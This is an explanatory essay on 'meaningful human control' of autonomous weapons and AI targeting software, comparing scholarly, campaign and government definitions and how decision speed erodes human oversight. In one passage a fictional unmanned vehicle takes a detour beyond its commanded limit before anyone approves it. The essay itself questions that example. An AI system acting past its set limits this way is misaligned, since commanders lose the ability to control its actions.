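# Meaningful human control of autonomous weapons: is there settled terminology for failures caused by speed?

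## What are autonomous weapons, and why does speed matter for human control?

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Navies have had such guns since about 1980 for shooting down incoming missiles. Machine learning and better sensors are now bringing the same ability to drones and other weapons that search for targets in less orderly places, where civilians may be nearby.

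Many governments and campaign groups hold that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Roughly, this means that human involvement must be substantial and not merely formal, though the exact requirements are disputed. A frequent worry is that speed can prevent such control, because a person can be present, and even approve an attack, without having had time to assess it. This worry applies to weapons that fire on their own and to software that only advises a person on what to attack.

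### Three kinds of system

The best-known definitions of autonomous weapons are American. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive, so the wording may change.

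One example is the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships carry as a last defence against missiles that have got past other defences. In automatic mode it does everything itself, from searching the sky to firing and checking whether it has hit. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), a public fact file, gives a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, so the gun can empty its magazine in about 21 seconds. The gun is automated mainly because a missile flying a little below the speed of sound covers three kilometres in about ten seconds, which is too little time for a crew to discuss each missile before it hits the ship.

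Even this example is classified inconsistently. Human Rights Watch, in *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early case for banning autonomous weapons, classed the Phalanx as "automatic" rather than fully autonomous because such a gun follows a pre-programmed sequence in a structured setting. The Pentagon counts a gun that picks and engages its own targets as autonomous even if a sailor can stop it, and its directive puts such guns in an "operator-supervised" subcategory. The Pentagon also exempts supervised systems from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons if they defend a crewed ship or base against "time-critical or saturation attacks". Lack of time is therefore already an accepted reason to let defensive guns choose their targets.

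A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets that a person has selected, though it may automate other steps. For example, a missile that a pilot fires at a particular aircraft is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the target, even though the missile steers itself after launch and the pilot may have no further control over it. The Pentagon also treats missiles that lock on only after launch as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

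Decision-support systems are software, not weapons. They analyse data and recommend targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) describes one example, Israel's Habsora, also known as the Gospel. It reportedly cross-references telephone, image and location data, for instance to check that a suspect phone is at a given address, and then suggests targets to intelligence analysts. With such software, a person always makes at least one decision before a strike. Sari adds that in some cases the person still has a real choice, while in others the software may leave them only to confirm its recommendation.

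The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how people choose to operate it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the Altius drone as an example. Its maker, the American company Anduril, has marketed it as able to complete a mission while an operator only supervises, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drone therefore reportedly works as a semi-autonomous weapon, even though it has the technical capacity of an autonomous one.

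Delay can also affect whether a weapon counts as autonomous. Under the American definition, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular tank formation. Just Security gives the example of a commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation that a scout saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the swarm then hunts for individual tanks in the area, it is hard to argue that a person selected them, and the directive does not settle the question.

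### In, on and out of the loop

A second vocabulary, older and more popular, describes the human's role. Under the definitions Human Rights Watch used in 2012, a weapon with a human *in* the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop can do both by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. A weapon with the human *out of* the loop can do both without any human input. "In the loop" corresponds roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised ones.

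These labels describe a person's role but not what the person can do in it. In 2005 the US Army deployed a land-based version of the Phalanx in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar shells. Its operator was on the loop, with a veto. The defence writer Peter Singer, whom Human Rights Watch quoted in 2012, put the time for using that veto at half a second, and added that few operators were willing to challenge what they saw as the machine's better judgment. The operator of Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, is *in* the loop, because the system recommends a response and a person gives the order to fire. But the order has to come almost at once or the interception fails. Both operators had almost no time to do anything except go along with the system, even though their roles are labelled as different kinds of human control.

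Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous whenever supervision was so limited that the human was "effectively" out of the loop. That is sensible, but it leaves unclear how limited supervision must be to meet that standard. The Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised weapon does mention time, since operators must be able to step in before "unacceptable levels of damage occur". This is a design requirement, however, and an operator may still lack the time or knowledge to intervene in a particular situation.

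Officials nevertheless rely on the labels. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in 2026 that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Michael Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that American policy on these weapons does not require a human in the loop. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and nobody has fixed what level is appropriate. Anthropic, an AI company, refused to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, objects that such a red line seems to treat the mere presence of an authorising human as the central safeguard.

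### Tempo, and why armies want more of it

Tempo is the rate at which a force completes cycles of observing, deciding and acting. The usual model of this cycle comes from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and air force colonel, who split it into four steps: observe (collect information), orient (work out what it means), decide and act. The action changes the situation, and the cycle begins again.

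Boyd was interested in what happens when two opponents each go through such a cycle. If one side completes its cycle faster, the other is always reacting to a situation that has already passed, and its reactions fit worse and worse. The advantage comes from being faster than the other side, rather than from reaching any particular speed. This matters for human control because the race has no natural end, since whatever speed one army reaches gives the other a reason to go faster.

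Software helps most with the first two steps because it can sort through far more images and signals than analysts can. The British army tested ASGARD, a prototype digital targeting system, at a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its promoters said it could cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. In the American-led air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, senior officials credited AI-enabled targeting with much of the campaign's pace and scale. The Maven Smart System reportedly played a large part in that targeting.

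Once machines have sped up every other step, the human decision is the slowest one. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text for a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop" and discusses future systems in which AI starts the action and people monitor it. It also says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

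Speed can limit the time a person has for judgment even when no single decision is urgent. An incoming rocket forces one quick decision, whereas software that recommends targets can create time pressure through the number of decisions it requires. If a program listed sixty targets an hour for one officer, the officer would have about a minute for each, even if every target were a building that could not move.

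Faster software does not have to rush the people who use it. NDTV reports that several targeting experts hope more automation will catch mistakes, for example by comparing a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. The time saved could go into checking targets or into more strikes, and commanders decide which.

### The work that needs time

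Most of what there is to check about an attack comes from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. The rule of distinction requires those who plan or decide on an attack to direct it only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. The rule of proportionality prohibits them from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the anticipated military advantage. They must also take precautions. They must take constant care to spare civilians, choose weapons and methods that limit harm, and, under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one.

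As Sari explains, nobody can weigh proportionality before verifying the target, because the rule applies only to attacks on military objectives. NATO's procedure for planned strikes has six phases, in which staff develop a candidate target, test the intelligence behind it, review whether it is lawful and rank it against others. The crew must then positively identify the target before firing. Armed forces were trading detail for speed well before AI entered the process. For targets that turn up unexpectedly and need an immediate response, NATO uses a shorter procedure, which may leave less known about the target.

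How much checking the law requires depends on what is "feasible" in the circumstances, including the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that a force that chooses a fast, AI-driven way of fighting has created its own time pressure, so it cannot use that pressure as an excuse for skipping precautions. The argument is strong where the target would still have been there an hour later. It is much weaker for a ship's crew facing a missile, because the attacker created the time pressure.

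The operator of an autonomous weapon also approves a category of target, such as a type of enemy vehicle, before the weapon finds a particular one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of IHL, holds that people must finish verifying targets before they launch. Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty to verify concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it before the weapon has found one. If Sari is right, some of the checking has to happen after activation, when events may be moving at machine speed.

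### Where governments discuss it

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that had 127 member states in June 2024, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* (2024) by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office. The convention itself contains general provisions. Its five protocols contain the bans and restrictions on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and members can negotiate new protocols, as UNODA notes in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*.

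Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Despite its name, the group is a negotiating body of state delegations, open to every member. In 2023 the members told it to formulate the elements of a possible instrument "by consensus", according to the United Nations record of its August 2024 session. The Turkish news site Anews reported that in November 2026 they extended its work through 2027 and 2028 and left open whether the result will be legally binding.

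Consensus means that the group adopts a text without a vote, and only if no member objects. One state can therefore block a text that every other member supports, and it can also hold up procedure. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting without restrictions on observers, so the members met informally, according to a campaigner's account, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024). The UN General Assembly decides by vote. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in its First Committee calling for negotiations on an instrument.

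The rule also affects vocabulary, because a GGE text includes only terms that nobody blocked. A missing term may still have wide support. The group's remit is also limited to weapons, which excludes software that only recommends targets. States discussed that software separately in June 2026, in informal UN exchanges on military AI.

Hardly anyone disputes the basic worry about speed. Despite its focus on tempo, the Pentagon's new doctrine includes a warning against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and Human Rights Watch wants speed and scale kept within the "cognitive capacities of users". But several different things can go wrong. An analyst may trust a recommendation over contrary evidence. An officer may approve a list without reading it, or feel that the machine did the killing. A supervisor may spot an error but have no time to stop it. Two automated forces may escalate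 against each other before anyone on either side has made a decision. It matters which failure a writer or delegate has in mind, because extra seconds would help the supervisor but might make no difference to an officer who was never going to read the list.

Meaningful human control itself has no fixed meaning, and the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) argues that it has yet to become a clear and enforceable standard. Psychologists, lawyers, campaigners and diplomats all have words for some of the ways it can fail, but it is disputed whether they use the same words for the same failures.

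## How do scholars and campaigners define meaningful human control?

The phrase "meaningful human control" dates from *Killer Robots* (2013), a short paper on British policy by Article 36, a UK campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. A minister had told Parliament the month before that weapons would "always be under human control". The group welcomed the promise but thought it left too much open. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had discussed an unmanned aircraft that would fire based on its own sensors, without human approval. The ministry thought this was only a small technical step away, and would be legal if the aircraft's control system properly assessed the rules of international humanitarian law. Article 36 wanted a standard that would prevent a government from deploying such an aircraft and claiming it was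 under human control because somebody had set the limits of the mission.

Its paper sets out three requirements: information, action and accountability. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object has been identified as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

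The group also asked for control over "individual attacks". Without those words, a commander who approves a mission in the morning could claim control over everything the weapon does that afternoon. One attack may include several target objects, so a person need not decide on every tank separately. But the group thought control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each need "specific timely consideration of the target, context and anticipated effects". This phrase, the closest the paper comes to a condition about time, implies that somebody must think about each attack at the right moment, but the group did not specify how long they need. In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button on a computer's instruction.

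UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that people were using "meaningful human control" without its original ending, "over individual attacks", and that the shortened phrase could refer to control over weapon systems, over their critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or over attacks. The difference matters because careful design and testing might count as control over a weapon system, but hardly as control over an attack. The Lieber Institute finds two uses of the term even within the 2013 paper, as a duty that applies to each attack and as the threshold for deciding which weapons to ban. Campaigners emphasised the threshold. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic, describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that would select and engage targets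 without meaningful human control, so by definition none could meet the threshold.

### Informed, conscious decisions

In May 2014, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a campaigning group that included Article 36 staff, listed minimum standards for meaningful human control that included an explicit condition about time. A commander must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes. The commander must also be mentally engaged in the attack and have "sufficient time for deliberation" on the target, the need to attack it and the likely side effects. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

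Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for an American think tank, thought these standards described a kind of control that has almost never existed in war. Soldiers have lacked full awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a rock once they have thrown it. Horowitz and Scharre started instead from weapons that armed forces already use without much controversy, and asked what kind of control people have over them. They arrived at three components:

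- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- They have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the force has trained its operators, so that they can control it effectively.

To show what this excludes, they describe a person in a room who must press a button whenever a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences, so their control is far from meaningful.

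Time to deliberate is not one of the components. Horowitz and Scharre say that a fighter pilot with only seconds to decide on a missile shot has meaningful control, even if all the information came from sensors and computers. Troops entering a room may have fractions of a second to decide. The components still imply a weak condition about time, because a person cannot make an informed decision without a chance to take in the information. Training, rules of engagement and earlier decisions by other people can reduce how much the person has to think about at the last moment.

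Because this method takes current practice as the standard, it is poorly suited to detecting when people have already lost control of a weapon in common use. Horowitz and Scharre count supervised defensive systems, which at least 30 countries had, as adequately controlled. Yet their real-world example of an accountability gap is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

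### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have tried to define the kind of control that carries responsibility. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone on a powerful drug may fail the first test, and someone who has been brainwashed may fail the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process and turn the two tests into requirements for designers.

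The "tracking" condition requires the system to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". This includes how the system would behave if the circumstances were different. If there were children at the target, the system would register them and the attack would change accordingly. If there were none, it would not report any. A system that gets the right answer for the wrong reason does not meet the condition. The paper's example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had only learned that photographs of wolves tend to have snow in them, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

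The "tracing" condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system be in a position to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The analogy is with a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink.

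Neither condition mentions time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that the person in control has to be close to the event in space or time. They therefore reject the view, held by the philosopher Peter Asaro among others, that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. In their aviation example, two aircraft are about to collide, and the pilots by default defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system because they have only a split second. If the system then leaves a pilot no way to avoid a crash, responsibility may go back to the pilot's failure to check it beforehand, or to the people who designed or maintained it. By the same reasoning, a lack of time at the critical moment does not necessarily end human control if somebody had time earlier and used it well.

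Time pressure can still matter. The authors accept that someone may cause an outcome yet lack "the psychological capacity to respond appropriately under the circumstances", which could describe a rushed operator. They also doubt that commanders can assess everything they need to know about an autonomous weapon before using it, so moving the decision earlier does not guarantee that they will make it properly.

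The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) thinks that the tracking condition asks too much. He gives the example of an office thermostat set to 72°F. A colleague who becomes ill in the cold is coming to visit, which is a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, but Wood concludes that the person who set it and forgot about the colleague was careless and still in control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that the required reliability varies with the purpose, so they could answer that a weapon has to respond to far more than a thermostat does. But Wood is right that a careless person can be in full control of a simple tool.

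### Control that varies with the weapon

The law professor Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini doubt that one standard can fit every weapon. A rule that requires human control only at the planning stage would allow a drone to hunt on its own for hours, while a rule that no weapon may ever choose a target would ban guns that protect ships from missiles. Their paper *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) therefore keeps the purposes of control fixed and lets the amount vary.

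Amoroso and Tamburrini identify three purposes of human control. A human must act as a fail-safe who catches the machine's errors before they harm civilians, must be someone a court could hold criminally responsible, and must be the moral agent behind any decision to take a life. To describe how much control these purposes require, they use five levels, slightly modified from those in Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. Sharkey, the chair of ICRAC, adapted his levels from research on how people supervise machines.

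1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and engages targets, and a supervising human can veto its choices.
5. A program selects and engages targets within the goals of the mission, with no further human involvement.

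The default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions at level 3 or 4 through "bridge rules", which are if-then statements about what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against incoming objects such as missiles, and operates in a sufficiently orderly setting, level 4 is enough. Level 3 could be acceptable against people in places without civilians, such as the high seas, or against targets that humans chose during planning. Level 5 is incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on area and time are so tight that the operator is really choosing the target.

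No level specifies a minimum time, but speed is one of the main reasons for the strict default. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that if attack weapons keep getting faster, a human with a veto will end up giving "perfunctory supervision" to decisions made at superhuman speed, with only an illusion of control. They argue that their default would tie the pace of attacks to human thinking and reaction times, except in certain defensive systems. They also want operators to receive understandable information and an account of why the machine proposes a target, but these are of little use if operators have no time to read them.

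### When time is short, and who made it short

These definitions grew out of the debate about weapons that select targets themselves. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) apply the idea to decision-support systems, where a person always has the formal power to say no, and call this "extended" meaningful human control. The person must be able to judge whether the software's inferences are true, form "pondered and well-informed judgments" about its recommendations, evaluate the likely effects of acting on them, and filter out bad advice. They do not specify how many seconds this requires, but it is hard to see how anyone could ponder without time, so their definition comes close to making time to deliberate an explicit condition.

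They distinguish two ways in which time can run short. Scarcity is *inherent* when the situation sets the limit. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and leaders must detect it, confirm it and decide what to do in that time. Some people hope that AI would detect launches faster and leave more minutes for the decision. The authors reply that even a highly accurate system can produce a rare false alarm, and that people must check each warning because the stakes are so high. Checking takes time, especially if nobody can see how the system reached its conclusion, and may use up all the time that the software saved. The argument is plausible, but it depends on whether checking an AI warning takes more time than the AI saves. The authors give no figures, and people have to check warnings from older systems too.

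Scarcity is *induced* when people create it by choosing a faster pace. The paper's example is Israel's reported use of targeting software in Gaza. According to anonymous sources quoted in the Israeli press, automation raised output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day, superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced, and one source spent about 20 seconds on each target. If these reports are accurate, the targets themselves did not require decisions in 20 seconds.

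This distinction is useful because the remedies ought to differ. A commander can end induced scarcity by adding staff or accepting fewer strikes, but cannot make a missile fly more slowly. Amoroso and colleagues nonetheless propose the same remedies for both: interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions, clearly assigned responsibilities, and training that makes operators sceptical of the software. A deliberate delay makes sense in an office that processes lists of buildings, but in a nuclear warning centre it could use up minutes that cannot be recovered.

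Competition over speed also makes it harder to distinguish a chosen pace from an imposed one, because each side chooses its own pace but experiences the other side's as a given.

### Deciding in advance

Wood's main argument concerns weapons that operate without supervision after launch. If meaningful human control requires a person to direct or oversee each attack as it happens, these weapons can never meet that requirement, and it becomes what Wood calls a "ban in disguise". It would also exclude missile defences that almost nobody objects to. This reading cannot distinguish acceptable uses from unacceptable ones because it rejects every use in advance.

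Wood attributes this view to Article 36 and Human Rights Watch. The criticism fits Human Rights Watch well, since it has argued openly that only a ban can guarantee meaningful control. The criticism is less fair to Article 36's original paper. In that paper, Article 36 acknowledged that ships already carried automatic anti-missile systems. It reported the argument that such weapons are lawful if operators understand the sensors and limit where and for how long the weapons operate, and it complained that Britain had never defined those limits.

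Limits of this kind are central to Wood's own account. Suppose an anti-tank weapon can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a tractor. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night when farmers are indoors, and can program it to switch itself off after an hour. These choices narrow what the weapon can hit until its behaviour closely follows the commander's intention. Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending". The commander deliberates during planning and does not need to do so when the weapon fires.

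Circumstances can change between planning and firing. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of Israel's Harpy, a drone that can search for enemy radars for up to nine hours, during which the enemy may move a radar next to a hospital. Wood agrees that users must take more precautions as the time and distance between launch and impact increase. But Wood would allow an unsupervised weapon by default if its users have planned well, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid it until states have agreed that this kind of use is safe. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith, which makes the account less informative about a force whose planners are under pressure to hurry.

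Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, go further and would replace "control" with "command". The term "meaningful human command" comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt. In Devitt's version, people write instructions for a machine in advance, much as patients write advance directives about their medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base theirs on mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. They note that existing definitions of meaningful human control commonly require enough time for an operator to understand incoming information and intervene. They argue that this kind of direct control cancels the speed advantage that was a reason for using the machine. They therefore think a commander should set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and let the machine decide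 within them.

Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree makes a 7% detour necessary, the message does not get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves it partway through. They present this as the disciplined initiative one would hope for from a good soldier. But the machine also exceeded its limits before anyone could respond, which is easy to accept because it was saving a life. If the vehicle had been looking for targets, late approval would have been worth much less. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not carry over to machines.

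### Paying attention

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, an opinion article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Holland Michel (2026) wants to keep "control" but replace "meaningful" with "mindful". One complaint is that "meaningful" is too passive, because a force can have an off switch, a chain of command and a checklist without anyone being obliged to use them at any given moment. Under mindful human control, the user must be present, conscious and undistracted, and must notice when tiredness, stress or bias is affecting their judgment. An interface could help by making users confirm from other sources that no civilians are near a target before they can approve it. After an incident, investigators could also ask whether the user had been attentive.

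Holland Michel writes that "It is impossible to rush a mindful act," which makes time part of the definition. But the claim is doubtful as a general statement, since a trained pilot can be fully attentive for three seconds. A person can also have plenty of time and pay little attention. Holland Michel also calls mindfulness a measurable standard without explaining how to measure it, and concedes that it may be too late to change the diplomatic vocabulary.

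### One analyst, thirty seconds

The definitions are easiest to compare by applying them to a single case. A program recommends a strike on a house where it calculates that an enemy commander is staying. It shows an analyst an image, a location and a confidence score. The analyst has 30 seconds to approve or reject the strike, which will not go ahead without approval. The verdicts below apply definitions that were not written for exactly this case.

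| Definition | Time to deliberate | Is there meaningful control? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Implied | Only if the analyst can take in why the program chose the house and what the strike would do |
| ICRAC | Stated | Almost certainly not, unless the analyst already knew the target |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Weakly implied | Yes, if the analyst knows enough to judge that the strike is lawful |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Absent | Yes, if the strike would stop for the right reasons and someone responsible understands the system |
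| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Implied | Not by default, because the program selected the target |
| Amoroso and colleagues | Implied, and central | No, if 30 seconds is too short to test the recommendation |
| Wood | Absent at the moment of attack | Depends on the limits people set beforehand |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Absent at the moment of attack | Depends on the commander's orders and the machine's ability to follow them |
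| Holland Michel | Stated | Probably not, because the analyst is being rushed |

If the analyst gets 30 minutes instead of 30 seconds, the verdict improves under ICRAC's standards and those of Horowitz and Scharre, because the analyst can find out who else is in the house. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's model, the case remains at level 3 because the program still selected the target. If the analyst has 30 seconds but the program shows three houses and asks the analyst to pick one, the case is at level 2, which the model allows by default, even though the analyst has only ten seconds for each house. The levels alone do not account for this lack of time, though the requirement for understandable information might.

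Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, an analyst who approves everything might not weaken control if the program reliably detects civilians and a commander understands how it works. Even a careful analyst might fail to provide control if the program has learned to recognise an irrelevant feature that isn't visible on the screen, like the snow behind the wolves.

Thirty seconds may be ample for Horowitz and Scharre's pilot, who usually has to decide only whether an aircraft is hostile and is prepared for that decision by training and rules of engagement. The analyst has more to consider, including whether the information about the house is right, who else lives there and whether the expected harm would be excessive. If colleagues have already done that work, 30 seconds may be enough to confirm that nothing has changed, but otherwise the analyst is close to being the person with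 the light bulb.

The main disagreement is about whose thinking counts and when, rather than the number of seconds. ICRAC and Holland Michel look at the person who approves the strike, while Wood, like Hepworth and colleagues, looks mainly at the people who prepared it. A delegate and an engineer could both say that the analyst lacks meaningful human control, but one could mean that the analyst needs more time and the other that the software needs better tests.

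### Is the concept too vague?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that only appears to settle the problem. Holland Michel thinks this has happened, because the phrase can mean anything from a finger on the trigger to an engineer writing code years earlier. The Lieber Institute finds the concept useful as a framework for legal reviews and weapon design, but doubts that it would work as a test in combat.

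Wood, though critical of the strictest readings, points out that scholars have refined the concept a great deal since Article 36's brief first account. The case of the analyst supports this, since most of the definitions are specific enough for a reader to reach a verdict or identify the facts that would decide it, although the verdicts conflict. The criticism that the phrase has no meaning is therefore out of date. A better criticism is that it has several meanings, so people can agree on the words while disagreeing about the analyst.

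Amoroso and Tamburrini treat meaningful human control as an approach whose details are meant to vary with the weapon, the target and the place, so no single sentence can define it. This postpones much of the difficulty, because the exceptions in their model will not be definite until states negotiate them.

Another reply is that the law of war already relies on imprecise standards. Article 36's paper observes that nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive in relation to military advantage, and that commanders must make a moral judgment. Armed forces apply the rule of proportionality anyway. The comparison only partly helps the defenders, because proportionality at least specifies what to weigh against what, whereas "meaningful" leaves open whether to judge control by the operator's understanding, the machine's reliability or the chance of holding someone responsible.

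Even the strictest definition, ICRAC's, is still vague about speed. It requires "sufficient" time for deliberation but gives no way to tell how much is sufficient. That presumably depends on the decision, the person and how much work others have already done. It also depends on how well people catch a machine's mistakes when they have to hurry, which is a factual question.

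## What wording have governments agreed on?

Governments have not tried to say how much time is sufficient. The only wording on human control that every member of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has accepted is in a non-binding report that its Group of Governmental Experts adopted in September 2026. The report treats "control and human judgment" as necessary for using autonomous weapons lawfully. Delegates argued over these words for years, and in the final week over their order. Much of the dispute was about time, because a person can finish judging before launching a weapon, whereas "control" suggests that somebody can still affect what the weapon does after launch.

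### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American wording is slightly older than "meaningful human control". The U.S. Department of Defense issued the first version of its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, the year before Article 36's paper. The directive required weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The 2023 version keeps this requirement, changing only "shall be designed" to "will be designed".

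A weapon meets the requirement if people can exercise judgment when they use it. Other rules govern whether they actually do. For example, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's summary of the directive, people who authorise or operate these weapons must act with "appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war. The directive applies only to weapons, so the phrase does not cover software that recommends targets.

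American diplomats have defended this approach in Geneva. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", which several delegations wanted to apply at every stage of a weapon's life. The United States prefers to cite eleven guiding principles that the GGE adopted in 2019 with American help. Under those principles, international humanitarian law (IHL) applies in full and humans cannot hand responsibility for compliance to machines.

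The American definition of an autonomous weapon helps explain why "control" is an awkward word for Washington. Once such a weapon is active, there may be nobody controlling it in the ordinary sense, though a commander can still judge beforehand where to send it and what it may attack. "Judgment" describes that earlier decision, while a duty of "control" could be read as banning weapons the Pentagon permits.

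The phrase may soon have more legal force, even though a presidential memorandum has ordered a rewrite of the directive. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's June 2026 draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". This is stricter than the directive because it covers what people do as well as what the design allows. The relevant sections also cover military AI in general, so they might apply to targeting software. But this is only one committee's draft, and it defines "appropriate" no more precisely than the directive does.

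Even close allies of the United States use different wording. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, Australia's coalition partners have three official wordings.

### "Context-appropriate human judgement and control"

The GGE tried to find a compromise by using both nouns. In 2025 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a draft with the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and asked delegations what they understood by it. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a campaign group's account of the talks, lists some of the questions, including whether people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selected and engaged a target, and which factors should decide the necessary "amount and timing".

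The phrase was still there in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December. (LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Under this draft, context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law, in particular IHL. This makes human control a means of obeying the law rather than a separate duty. The draft then lists measures by which states "should" ensure it, among others:

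- They operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with due regard for ethics.
- They ensure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements.
- They ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
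- They ensure that people can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner", and/or fit it with a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it automatically.
- They confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

None of these measures guarantees anyone a minimum time to think. The limits on duration and engagements reduce the possible damage by restricting how much a weapon can do between human decisions. If a commander allows three engagements in an hour, the weapon cannot carry out thirty, however fast it is. But all three could happen within a few seconds, leaving no time for anyone to notice a mistake after the first.

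The phrase "in a timely manner" is the closest the draft comes to a condition about speed, and the "and/or" weakens it. A drone that disables itself after an hour could satisfy the measure even if nobody could stop it sooner.

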